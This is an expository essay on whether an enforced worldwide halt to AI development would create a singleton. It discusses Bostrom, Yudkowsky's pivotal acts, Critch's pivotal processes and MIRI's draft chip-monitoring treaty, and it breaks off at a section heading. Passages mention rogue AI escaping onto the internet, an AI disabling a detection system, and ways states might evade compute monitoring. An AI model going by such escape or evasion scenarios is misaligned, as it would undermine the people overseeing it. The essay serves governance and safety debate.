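# Whether an Enforced Global Halt to AI Recreates a Singleton

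## What a singleton is, and what an enforced halt would be

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which nobody can overrule or displace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s in his work on the long-term future of humanity, and people who study AI risk later adopted it. An enforced global halt is a proposed worldwide, verified ban on AI development beyond a set level, with sanctions or force against anyone who breaks it. Critics argue that such a ban can hold only if some authority has the powers of a singleton. Defenders reply that states can agree on a ban, and police it, without putting anyone in charge of the world. Who is right depends partly on facts about chips, inspectors and armies, and partly on the meaning of "singleton", which people use in at least two ways.

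### Bostrom's definition and his examples

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. From these examples, he seems to have had in mind roughly what a national government does at home, but on a global scale.

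The phrase "at the highest level" rules out independent rivals within reach. Bostrom notes that even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations nearby. By the same reasoning, a body that gave orders to nearly every state but had to bargain with one well-armed outsider would not qualify.

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. These all have an identifiable ruler or government, but two of his other examples do not. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to hold the same basic values. Bostrom would treat those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency"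 in his broad sense. The second is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people live by it, and can detect and punish breaches well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. The result is a singleton, provided the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour by world society as a whole.

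The moral code is the example that bears most directly on treaties. It often appears in a shorter form, as "global norms" that include effective provisions for their own enforcement. That wording comes from Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, which lists it between a single dominant AI and an alien overlord. Bostrom had already listed a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own stability and enforcement in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he pointed to an unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Miller for a scenario of this kind. The 2004 list also includes "a stable alliance of leading powers", which is even closer to a treaty between great powers.

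The longer texts set a higher bar than the short form, which, read alone, seems to cover any treaty with penalties. The 2006 code has to steer world society as a whole. The 2004 alliance has to lack outside competitors and regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. A fisheries agreement with fines meets neither standard. A halt to AI is a harder case, because Bostrom lists an outright ban on creating the most dangerous kinds of agent among the measures such an alliance might need. He was writing about evolutionary competition among future minds, but a ban on superintelligence looks much like that measure.

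### A strict and a broad reading

On a strict reading, a singleton is one supreme agency that holds both of the powers in Bostrom's definition. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, stays close to this reading. It gives the example of a world government with mind-control and surveillance technologies, and adds that a singleton could allow diverse forms of organisation inside it, within strict limits.

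On a broad definition, a singleton is any arrangement that can solve global coordination problems, situations where everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to. A topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, uses this broad sense, counting humanity as a singleton if it manages to "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

Both readings have support in Bostrom's writing. In 2006 he called the ability to solve global coordination problems the one essential property that all singletons share. Strictly, this makes the ability a necessary condition, so something that isn't a singleton might have it too. In his 2014 book he went further and treated it as the defining characteristic, so that any form of agency able to solve *all* major global coordination problems is a singleton. A body that stopped the development of superintelligence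 might not meet that definition, because it would have solved one very large problem but might be unable to solve others, such as those over trade, climate or nuclear weapons.

Two readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about whether an authority with one narrow power counts as a singleton. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on the book, diegocaleiro argued that a singleton could be able to counter abrupt changes in evolution and nothing else, and still serve the purpose for which Bostrom had introduced the idea. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a singleton with so limited a capacity would not be very important, and that he was not even sure what it would mean. The exchange applies to AI bans only by analogy, because its subject was evolutionary pressure and Christiano's doubt rested partly on a different view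 of how the future will go.

An authority that *uses* its power narrowly can still be a singleton. Bostrom's 2014 book allows for a singleton that only upholds rules laid down in a treaty. Such a body would be a singleton because of what it could do, however seldom it did it. So under either reading, a promise of restraint by the halt's authority would not settle whether it is a singleton.

For the purpose of checking an actual halt, the definition and the essential property break down into four marks:

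1. There is one highest decision-maker, with no independent power beside or above it.
2. That decision-maker is secure against all challengers, including its own members and staff.
3. It has effective control over major features of social life, of the order of taxation and territory.
4. It can solve global coordination problems.

The strict reading requires the first three, and the fourth largely follows from them. The broad reading requires only the fourth, so the two readings can give different verdicts on the same halt. Any halt that works would stop an arms race, and arms races come first on Bostrom's list of coordination problems, so on a loose version of the broad reading a successful halt is part of the way to a singleton. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a world in which international treaties, among other outside factors, hold back self-improving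 machines before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the paper defines as effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. The paper classes this world as multipolar, with several independent powers remaining, but leaves open that a singleton might emerge later as power shifts among those involved. Some versions of this world could also fit Bostrom's "stable alliance of leading powers", which he counts as a singleton.

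### What a singleton would be good for, and what makes it dangerous

Bostrom holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and he gives four kinds of problem that a good one could solve. It could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space that would use up shared resources, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts will happen without a singleton. It could prevent extreme inequality, for instance when one state or group gains a decisive technology such as superintelligence and uses it against everybody else. The winner might then become a singleton itself, but Bostrom thinks that one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. Finally, a singleton could steer evolution away from paths that lead to a world nobody would want.

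The main danger Bostrom sees is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people emigrate, foreign technology spreads in, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reformers. A singleton has no neighbours, so none of this can happen. He also lists extra layers of bureaucracy as a drawback, along with the risks of creating a singleton, especially if one nation tries to do so by force while others still have significant power. Surveillance and other security technologies might then make the resulting singleton permanent. In the 2004 paper he had already warned that a singleton might reduce some risks and raise others, including the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent. He still considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from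 Earth will eventually form a singleton, since human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies.

Most of the safeguards that a singleton would remove depend on there being other societies with different rules. An authority over AI alone could leave most of that variety in place, but no country could try different rules for AI and show by its success that the authority's rules were mistaken. How far Bostrom's dangers apply to a halt therefore depends on how many of the four marks its authority would have, and above all on whether anyone could remove that authority.

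### An enforced halt

A halt is meant to prevent superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and whose early versions might quickly build more advanced ones. Developers make today's AI systems through training, in which a program works through a huge body of text or other data and adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, in small steps that improve its output. The arithmetic runs on specialised processors called AI chips, which companies link together by the thousand in data centres. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single calculation such as one multiplication.

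An enforced global halt would forbid training AI beyond some limit anywhere in the world, and probably also research that would let smaller training runs reach the same result. Narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. International inspectors and national intelligence services would monitor compliance, mainly by tracking AI chips, because only a few companies can make them, while software is easy to copy and hide. States would punish violations, first with trade restrictions and asset freezes and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. A halt would therefore depend on continued monitoring and enforcement, unlike a pivotal act, which is a single decisive action, usually imagined as carried out with an advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

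The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published the most detailed draft of such a halt in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. An estimated 30 or so models had already passed ten times that level by 2025. The treaty would start as an agreement between the United States and China, which would govern it by unanimity in an Executive Council, while a staff organisation called the Coalition Technical Body tracked chips and inspected sites. Other states could join later, and members could withdraw on twelve months' notice. Members could impose sanctions on anyone who still tried to build superintelligence and, if all else failed, use narrowly targeted cyber or military force against them.

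### Where the two sides part

Critics start from the requirement that the halt apply everywhere. If one determined government can ignore the halt, it has failed, so the authority enforcing it must be able to compel even those who never agreed to it. That authority must also stay in place for as long as the danger lasts. The critics conclude that such an authority has no equal and can tolerate no challenger, whatever its founders call it. If chip monitoring then spreads to research, communications and trade, the authority also gains control over major features of social life.

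Defenders of the halt reject the first step. States consent to a treaty, keep their own armies and governments, and can refuse to join or later leave. International law generally works this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, people who doubt that it is law most often cite the absence of centralised enforcement and the role of state consent in making its rules. Defenders find these supposed defects reassuring, because a system without a central enforcer hardly resembles a world ruler. Critics reply that such a loose system could not stop a government that badly wanted superintelligence. Defenders then have to find a halt that is strong enough to hold but loose enough not to be a singleton, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

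The machinery used to enforce a halt does not determine whether the halt amounts to a singleton either. Bostrom and colleagues describe two broad ways to guard against catastrophic coordination failures. One is to strengthen existing global governance step by step. The other is to favour a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. They mention one means of doing this, a monitoring regime that detects and intercepts any move to use the technology destructively. A treaty among equals could use much the same inspectors and sensors.

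A council of seven people, or of two, can be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if it acts as one and no independent power remains outside it. His first example of a singleton is a democratic world republic, and he adds that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents and let its inhabitants or their representatives decide its goals. *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which proposes a world AI regulator, cites Bostrom's singleton as a reason to balance central and distributed authority. It recommends Switzerland as a model, where a council of seven acts as collective head of state. That arrangement protects against a dictator, but a world regulator that adopted it could still be a singleton.

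## Why one builder anywhere seems to call for one authority everywhere

Critics who claim that a halt needs a singleton rely on the centralizing logic, the inference that if one failure anywhere is fatal, a single authority must be able to stop it everywhere. People with very different plans accept most of the steps in this inference, and critics and defenders of a halt disagree mainly about the last one.

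### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A superintelligence would probably destroy civilisation if anyone built it with present methods, whoever they were.
2. The number of actors able to build one grows with time, as chips improve and algorithms spread.
3. At least one of them will build it unless something prevents them.
4. So something has to prevent every actor in the world, for as long as the danger lasts.
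5. Persuasion won't work on all of them, so someone must be able to stop the unwilling.
6. Only a single authority, above all others, can stop the unwilling everywhere.

The arguments for a pivotal act and for a halt share the first five steps. Supporters of a pivotal act then say that only a very powerful AI could stop unwilling builders, while supporters of a halt think governments could do so with their existing means. Supporters of a halt need not accept step 6, though critics think step 5 leads directly to it.

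*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is the best-known statement of the early steps. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability or better across most fields, to kill everyone. He argues that developers will have to get a dangerous system right on the first try that matters, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. They will also have little time, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He adds that if all the big actors held back together, they would only delay the danger, because weaker actors would catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stopped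 completely across the whole Earth.

The chance that someone builds superintelligence rises quickly with the number of actors able to build it. Suppose each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given period. With two actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 10 per cent. With six it is about 26 per cent, and with fifty about 92 per cent. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each actor's chance and n is the number of actors, and it approaches certainty as n grows. But this formula assumes that the actors decide independently. Governments that have agreed on a ban and watch one another don't decide independently, so an agreement could greatly lower the total risk without putting anyone in charge of all of them.

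Anyone who expects the first superintelligence to be safe, or expects defences to keep pace with dangerous systems, can reject step 1 of the argument. The later steps all assume that the danger is real and worldwide.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) applies the same reasoning to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of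 the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups on their territory from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

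Making such a world safe requires changing at least one of these features or stopping technological development. Bostrom thinks a general stop is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe if anyone managed it. He does see sense in giving up particular dangerous lines of research, and a halt to AI is a proposal of that limited kind.

He thinks that changing people's motives would help little against a weapon that anyone could use. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would let one such person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of destroyers needed for a catastrophe could vary by several orders of magnitude. If that number is equally likely to fall within each of five powers of ten, halving the number of willing people shifts their total by only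 about 0.3 of a power of ten, or 6 per cent of the range.

Bostrom is left with two remedies. One is preventive policing effective enough for a state to intercept almost anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate on vital security matters, including states that would rather not sign an agreement.

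The right remedy for a dangerous technology depends on who can misuse it. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The danger would then come from individuals, and states would have to police their populations intensively. He also imagines a weapon that only powerful states have but that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. In that case the danger would come from governments, and better policing at home would do little to restrain them. In a note, Bostrom puts the race to build superintelligence in this second category, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone less careful.

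If Yudkowsky is right that ever weaker actors will catch up, though, AI would move from the second situation towards the first. As long as a dangerous training run takes many thousands of specialised chips, a handful of governments could prevent it by restraining themselves and their companies. If it ever took only a home computer, preventing it might require the Panopticon. How much central control the argument supports therefore depends on the technology, and supporters of a halt want to freeze chips and algorithms partly to keep dangerous training from becoming that easy.

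Bostrom says the necessary global governance could rest on one dominant power or on strong multilateral institutions. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he would even accept a superpower that could impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. In his account, the authority need only be able to resolve the few coordination problems that could devastate civilisation. Such an authority could lack control over major features of social life, which is one mark of a singleton.

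The authority would still need to prevail over unwilling governments. Bostrom's example is a biological weapon that could kill billions if misused once. A state that refused to monitor its citizens closely enough, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would resemble a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a haven. Other states would have grounds to complain, and effective global governance would mean that someone could make that state comply. An authority that can overrule any government's constitution on a question of survival is close to a highest decision-maker, however few questions it handles.

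Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of these remedies and declines to judge whether they would be desirable overall, but he warns that a world government would be a single point of failure and that a surveillance system built for emergencies could later serve a tyrant. He suggests, as one safeguard, requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, accepted that the worry was coherent but doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and pointed to the harms of relying too heavily on governance. His doubt applies less to AI if one grants step 1, because supporters of a halt already consider AI dangerous and their argument doesn't depend on a general trend.

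### From building to stopping

Yudkowsky has drawn very different proposals from one set of premises. In the early 2000s he hoped the first superintelligence would be one its designers had made friendly to humanity. In a design he published in 2004, the machine would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. If the design had worked, the result would have been much like one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten.

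By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking for less. *AGI Ruin* calls for an AI that can safely perform one pivotal act, a very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which tiny machines would find and destroy the chips wherever they were. He says he doesn't advocate this. He uses it as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take, and chose it partly because he considered every known candidate politically unacceptable anyway.

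He also argues that no weak pivotal act exists. A sponge is safe, he says, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. An AI that could stop them would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous itself. The plan therefore depended on solving at least part of the alignment problem (getting a powerful AI to do what its makers intend) before anyone else built an unsafe system.

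In March 2023 Yudkowsky turned to governments, calling in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every GPU sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 MIRI, which had spent most of its history on the alignment problem, announced that it would put its effort into persuading governments to agree on a halt, because it judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's draft treaty followed about two months later.

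By then, the actor was a group of governments instead of a small team of researchers. The tools were inspections, sanctions and ordinary weapons, which governments already have, so nobody needed to build a dangerous AI to prevent one. The proposal had also become public. A pivotal act would have surprised nearly everyone, and in 2022 a LessWrong commenter wondered whether MIRI had a workable plan it was keeping secret. A treaty needs the support of legislatures and often of voters, so its supporters have to explain openly what they want.

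The premise and the required coverage stayed the same. The book's title is a short version of step 1, and the *TIME* article demanded a ban as complete as burning all GPUs. Yudkowsky had already allowed for such a halt in 2022, when he wrote that restraint could not work unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere.

Critics are therefore right that the halt descends from the older plan, but that doesn't make it the same plan. The shared steps require that nobody builds superintelligence, but they don't specify who would stop people from building it. The pivotal act was so alarming because a few people who answered to nobody would command a machine stronger than any army. A halt removes that machine. People were already disputing whether it would bring back a comparable power by other means in 2022, before anyone at MIRI had drafted a treaty.

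### The argument over pivotal acts

The dispute began with *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022). Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let every project continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he rejected the conclusion that the first group to have a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He thought that well before that point, a company would have developed surprising capabilities that it could show to influential people outside the field. Those people could then help regulate the technology, so no single lab would have to do everything by itself at the last minute.

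He argued mainly that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A lab planning to shut down its competitors needs employees willing to break laws and cross borders. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and as it grew, its own staff would stop trusting one another. Once it had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to act before its rivals could defend themselves. The rivals would hear of the plan, for instance from former employees, and would fear for their property and perhaps their lives. They would race harder and take more risks as a result.

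Critch agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he rejected the idea that the companies developing AGI should build these weapons, because he thought it matters who holds such a power. His examples of an emergency included an AGI that had escaped onto the internet and "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely", so even the mildest position in this debate allowed for using force against a state.

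Yudkowsky dismissed Idea A as impossible in practice, though he said he would talk differently about pivotal acts if it turned out to work. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the most detailed objection. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations but still had not banned it worldwide. He thought AI would be harder to ban, because everyone understands what a plague is and gain-of-function research has no huge industry behind it.

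Wentworth added that Critch had listed the problems with a unilateral act without comparing them with the problems of getting all major governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth had not counted the fear and panic that the intention to act would cause beforehand. Wentworth replied that, even with those reactions, aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, enough to outweigh everything else. Neither gave evidence that could settle how large these effects are. Wentworth's comparison also concerned the chance of carrying out the act, which leaves open what the people who carried it out would have to do the next day.

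Another commenter under the post argued that every government would treat a team that had melted the world's GPUs as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself against their armies, the governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and resume an even more hostile race. To make the act last, the team would need an AI able to defeat every military, and would then have to become the government itself or bring the existing ones under its influence. The commenter concluded that any pivotal act worthy of the name would turn the people behind it into an AI-powered world government. Another participant suggested that an AI could use propaganda, which might not anger governments, or release long-lasting nanomachines that destroyed chips and did little else. The commenter thought that propaganda on that scale was another way of governing the world, and that people would find ways around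 the nanomachines.

This strong point weakens the contrast between a single act and a lasting regime, because even if one decision were enough to burn the chips, a lasting authority would have to keep anyone from making more. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that the first AGI project would by default become a de facto world government, because its governing board would have the final say over the principles that its AGI follows. On that argument, the project would not have to attack its competitors to become one.

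Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), tried to keep the result of a pivotal act without having a single actor bring it about. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a distributed network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if various states and companies each set up parts of it. He argued that the process would be safer, because it could happen piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would think that one group was about to change the whole world. He did not predict that humanity would succeed, and he admitted that the process would require solving a great many coordination problems.

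Yudkowsky replied sarcastically by asking Critch to describe the global dictatorship that would run the emitters, and how it would monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence it would use against countries that refused, who would control its weapons, and whether anyone could be sure the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

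Another reader asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. This reader understood a non-nuclear pulse weapon to be essentially a warhead, so every false alarm would mean a missile strike, possibly on another country. A different reader suggested that any system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complex and constantly updated, which would leave it open to hacking, and a capable AI could then disable the alarm before anyone fired.

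Yudkowsky was right to ask these questions, since Critch never said who would decide that an AI was rogue or who could order an emitter to fire. But his questions don't show that the answer must be a dictatorship. Each government could control the emitters on its own territory and make its own decisions. There would then be no global ruler, and no protection against a government that ran or protected a rogue project. Allowing foreigners to fire the emitters against a government's wishes would provide that protection, and would also give somebody the power that Yudkowsky described. Critch's process usefully spreads out the work of building the system, but it doesn't settle who commands it in a dispute.

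The two sides also disagreed about the word "safer". One participant pointed out that it can mean that a plan is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or that a disaster from any cause is less likely under the plan. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held back tests, which prevented harm from faulty ones, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Similarly, a slow process among many institutions might do no harm itself but still leave time for somebody to build a lethal AI. How much this matters depends on how soon one expects such an AI, and the two sides differed greatly on that.

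### Everywhere by one, or everywhere by someone

Step 6 does not follow from the steps before it. "In every place, someone can stop a builder" and "someone can stop a builder in every place" sound alike, but the second means that a single authority covers every place. In logical notation, with S(y, x) for "authority y can stop builders in place x", the first is ∀x ∃y S(y, x) and the second is ∃y ∀x S(y, x). Every town can have a fire brigade without one brigade serving all towns. The danger of superintelligence supports the first claim, but only the second describes anything like a singleton.

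A second check on each state would help meet the objection that separate authorities are too unreliable when a single failure is fatal. Suppose that twenty states have enough chips to matter, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of preventing violations on its territory over some period. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, which is far too low if the alternative is extinction. A single world authority with the same 99 per cent record in each place would do no better. But if an independent authority caught 99 per cent of what each state missed, the chance of complete success would rise to about 99.8 per cent. Overlapping authorities of this kind would require each state to let outsiders look closely at what it does.

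A harder problem arises when the local authority is itself the builder. A government can run a secret project or stop believing in the danger, and then its own police won't enforce the halt, so somebody outside has to be able to stop it. That still doesn't require one authority above all others. Two great powers might each be able to stop the other, and both might be able to stop everyone else, so that every actor could be stopped by another.

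This arrangement can fail in two ways. The great powers might agree to break the ban together, and nobody could stop them. They would then be acting much like the "stable alliance of leading powers" on Bostrom's list. Or one of them might be so well armed that the other would not dare to act against it, and it would keep to the ban only as long as it wanted to. Bostrom notes that the Cold War superpowers achieved only limited disarmament over several decades, even though both recognised the danger of nuclear annihilation. He attributes this to the lack of any authority able to compel them.

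Step 6 holds only in a weaker form. A lasting halt requires every actor either to restrain itself or to face others who are able and willing to stop it. If the strongest states restrain themselves, the halt does not need a supreme authority, but it depends on their continued agreement. A halt that must survive even its strongest member's refusal is hard to achieve without something close to a singleton. Steps 1 to 5 seem to imply that the halt must be this strong, because even one exception could be fatal. But even a single authority could not fully guarantee the halt, since it might decide to build superintelligence itself, and nobody would be left to stop it.

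Some people would call a successful treaty a pivotal act. Critch used the term for the work of a single agent, such as a person, an institution or an AI. Yudkowsky had defined it by its result, as a good event that decisively improves humanity's chances, regardless of how many agents bring it about. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that pivotal acts are not inherently unilateral and that an ordinary moratorium counts as one if it helps. This participant doubted that a moratorium with today's enforcement tools would last long enough, and suggested using limited AI systems to strengthen it, for instance through better cybersecurity and control of chips. The opponent replied that any act involving superhuman enforcement tools should count as unilateral, even with a government behind it, because it would surprise almost everyone else with influence.

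A treaty that stopped superintelligence for long enough would be a pivotal act by Yudkowsky's definition, though one carried out by many states. It could be a pivotal process by Critch's definition, provided that the states carried it out through separate institutions. If they handed the whole task to one body that could act against any of them, a single actor would again be carrying out the halt, even though many governments had signed the treaty.

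## What has to be watched, and why the watched area tends to grow

Seven of the draft treaty's fifteen articles deal with monitoring. They cover where the world's AI chips are, what people use them for, and what AI researchers may work on. Whether this monitoring resembles a singleton's depends on who sees the information and whether the monitoring can stay confined to data centres.

### Finding the chips

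Monitoring starts with locating the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal in computing capacity to one NVIDIA H100. It requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that its government has declared to the Coalition Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work together on one job, so owners can't escape the rule by spreading them over several rooms.

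Each government would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory, move it into a declared facility and send the Technical Body a register of locations, chip types and serial numbers. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days. National police and intelligence services would do most of the searching, using sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews with people who build data centres, and sting operations against smugglers. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Smaller clusters might have to move to a bigger site, where their owners would use them remotely, much as companies already do with rented computing power.

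Big sites would be easy to find, since a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips draws about as much power as a small city. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues allow two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the treaty text gives governments 120 days to find them all. They also think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so official sales records would miss many chips.

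New chips should be easier to track. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Technical Body would coordinate monitoring from the factory to the data centre and would have to approve every transfer of AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the body had certified their destruction. A factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

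### Watching what the chips do

Locating a chip doesn't reveal what it is computing, so the draft also limits training runs. Runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run in advance and hand over the training code, an estimate of the run's size and supervised access to the data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, with exemptions for things like medical technology.

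A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't stop people from using the released models, but they could limit how much people improve them.

Someone with an undeclared cluster just inside the limit of sixteen H100s would need only weeks for a training run that inspectors should have seen, but years for a forbidden one. If each H100 performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen of them perform 6.4×10¹⁵ per second. They would need about 18 days for 10²² FLOP and about 5 years for 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and 2 years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50 per cent utilisation.

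Linking several hidden clusters would shorten that time. Ten sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months at the slower speed, if linking them lost no efficiency. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected governments that wanted to cheat to try this kind of distributed training, and concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The draft treaty forbids both such networks and research to improve them.

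In the declared facilities, inspectors mainly have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. They could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. To check these limits, inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

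None of these methods has to work perfectly on its own, because chips have a limited number of working hours. If inspectors can account for enough of those hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. But it is hard to prove this when a government is trying to cheat. Rerunning jobs, for example, requires a computer that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

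If the Technical Body decides it can't verify what some chips are doing, their owners must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the same choice. States that don't trust chip monitoring could demand to see every workload in full, or they could let rival inspectors check that the hardware has no power. Cutting the power reveals very little about anyone's business, but it ends the income from running existing models.

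### Who receives the information

The Technical Body would hold the registers, transfer records, reports on training runs and inspection results. It would have to pass all of this, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Both countries would also use their own intelligence services for verification. Scher and colleagues gave the Technical Body no intelligence service, partly because no treaty has created one of the necessary quality.

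In an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new International Superintelligence Agency would instead have monitored the chips itself and kept what it learned about declared training runs confidential. It would have told member states only if it found a violation, and then all of them.

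The earlier agency would have known things about every country that no government knew. Under the November text, the central body has no secrets from either superpower, and each can check the other's claims against its own intelligence. That makes it much harder for the staff of the Technical Body to gain independent power. The arrangement is worse for other members. A French or Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code to officials who share their information with two foreign governments, while its own government would have no equal right to see what American and Chinese companies were doing.

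The draft offers some protection by barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site, and by allowing more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at military or intelligence facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that such differences in treatment could hurt the agreement if members found them unfair.

### Why the 16-chip limit moves

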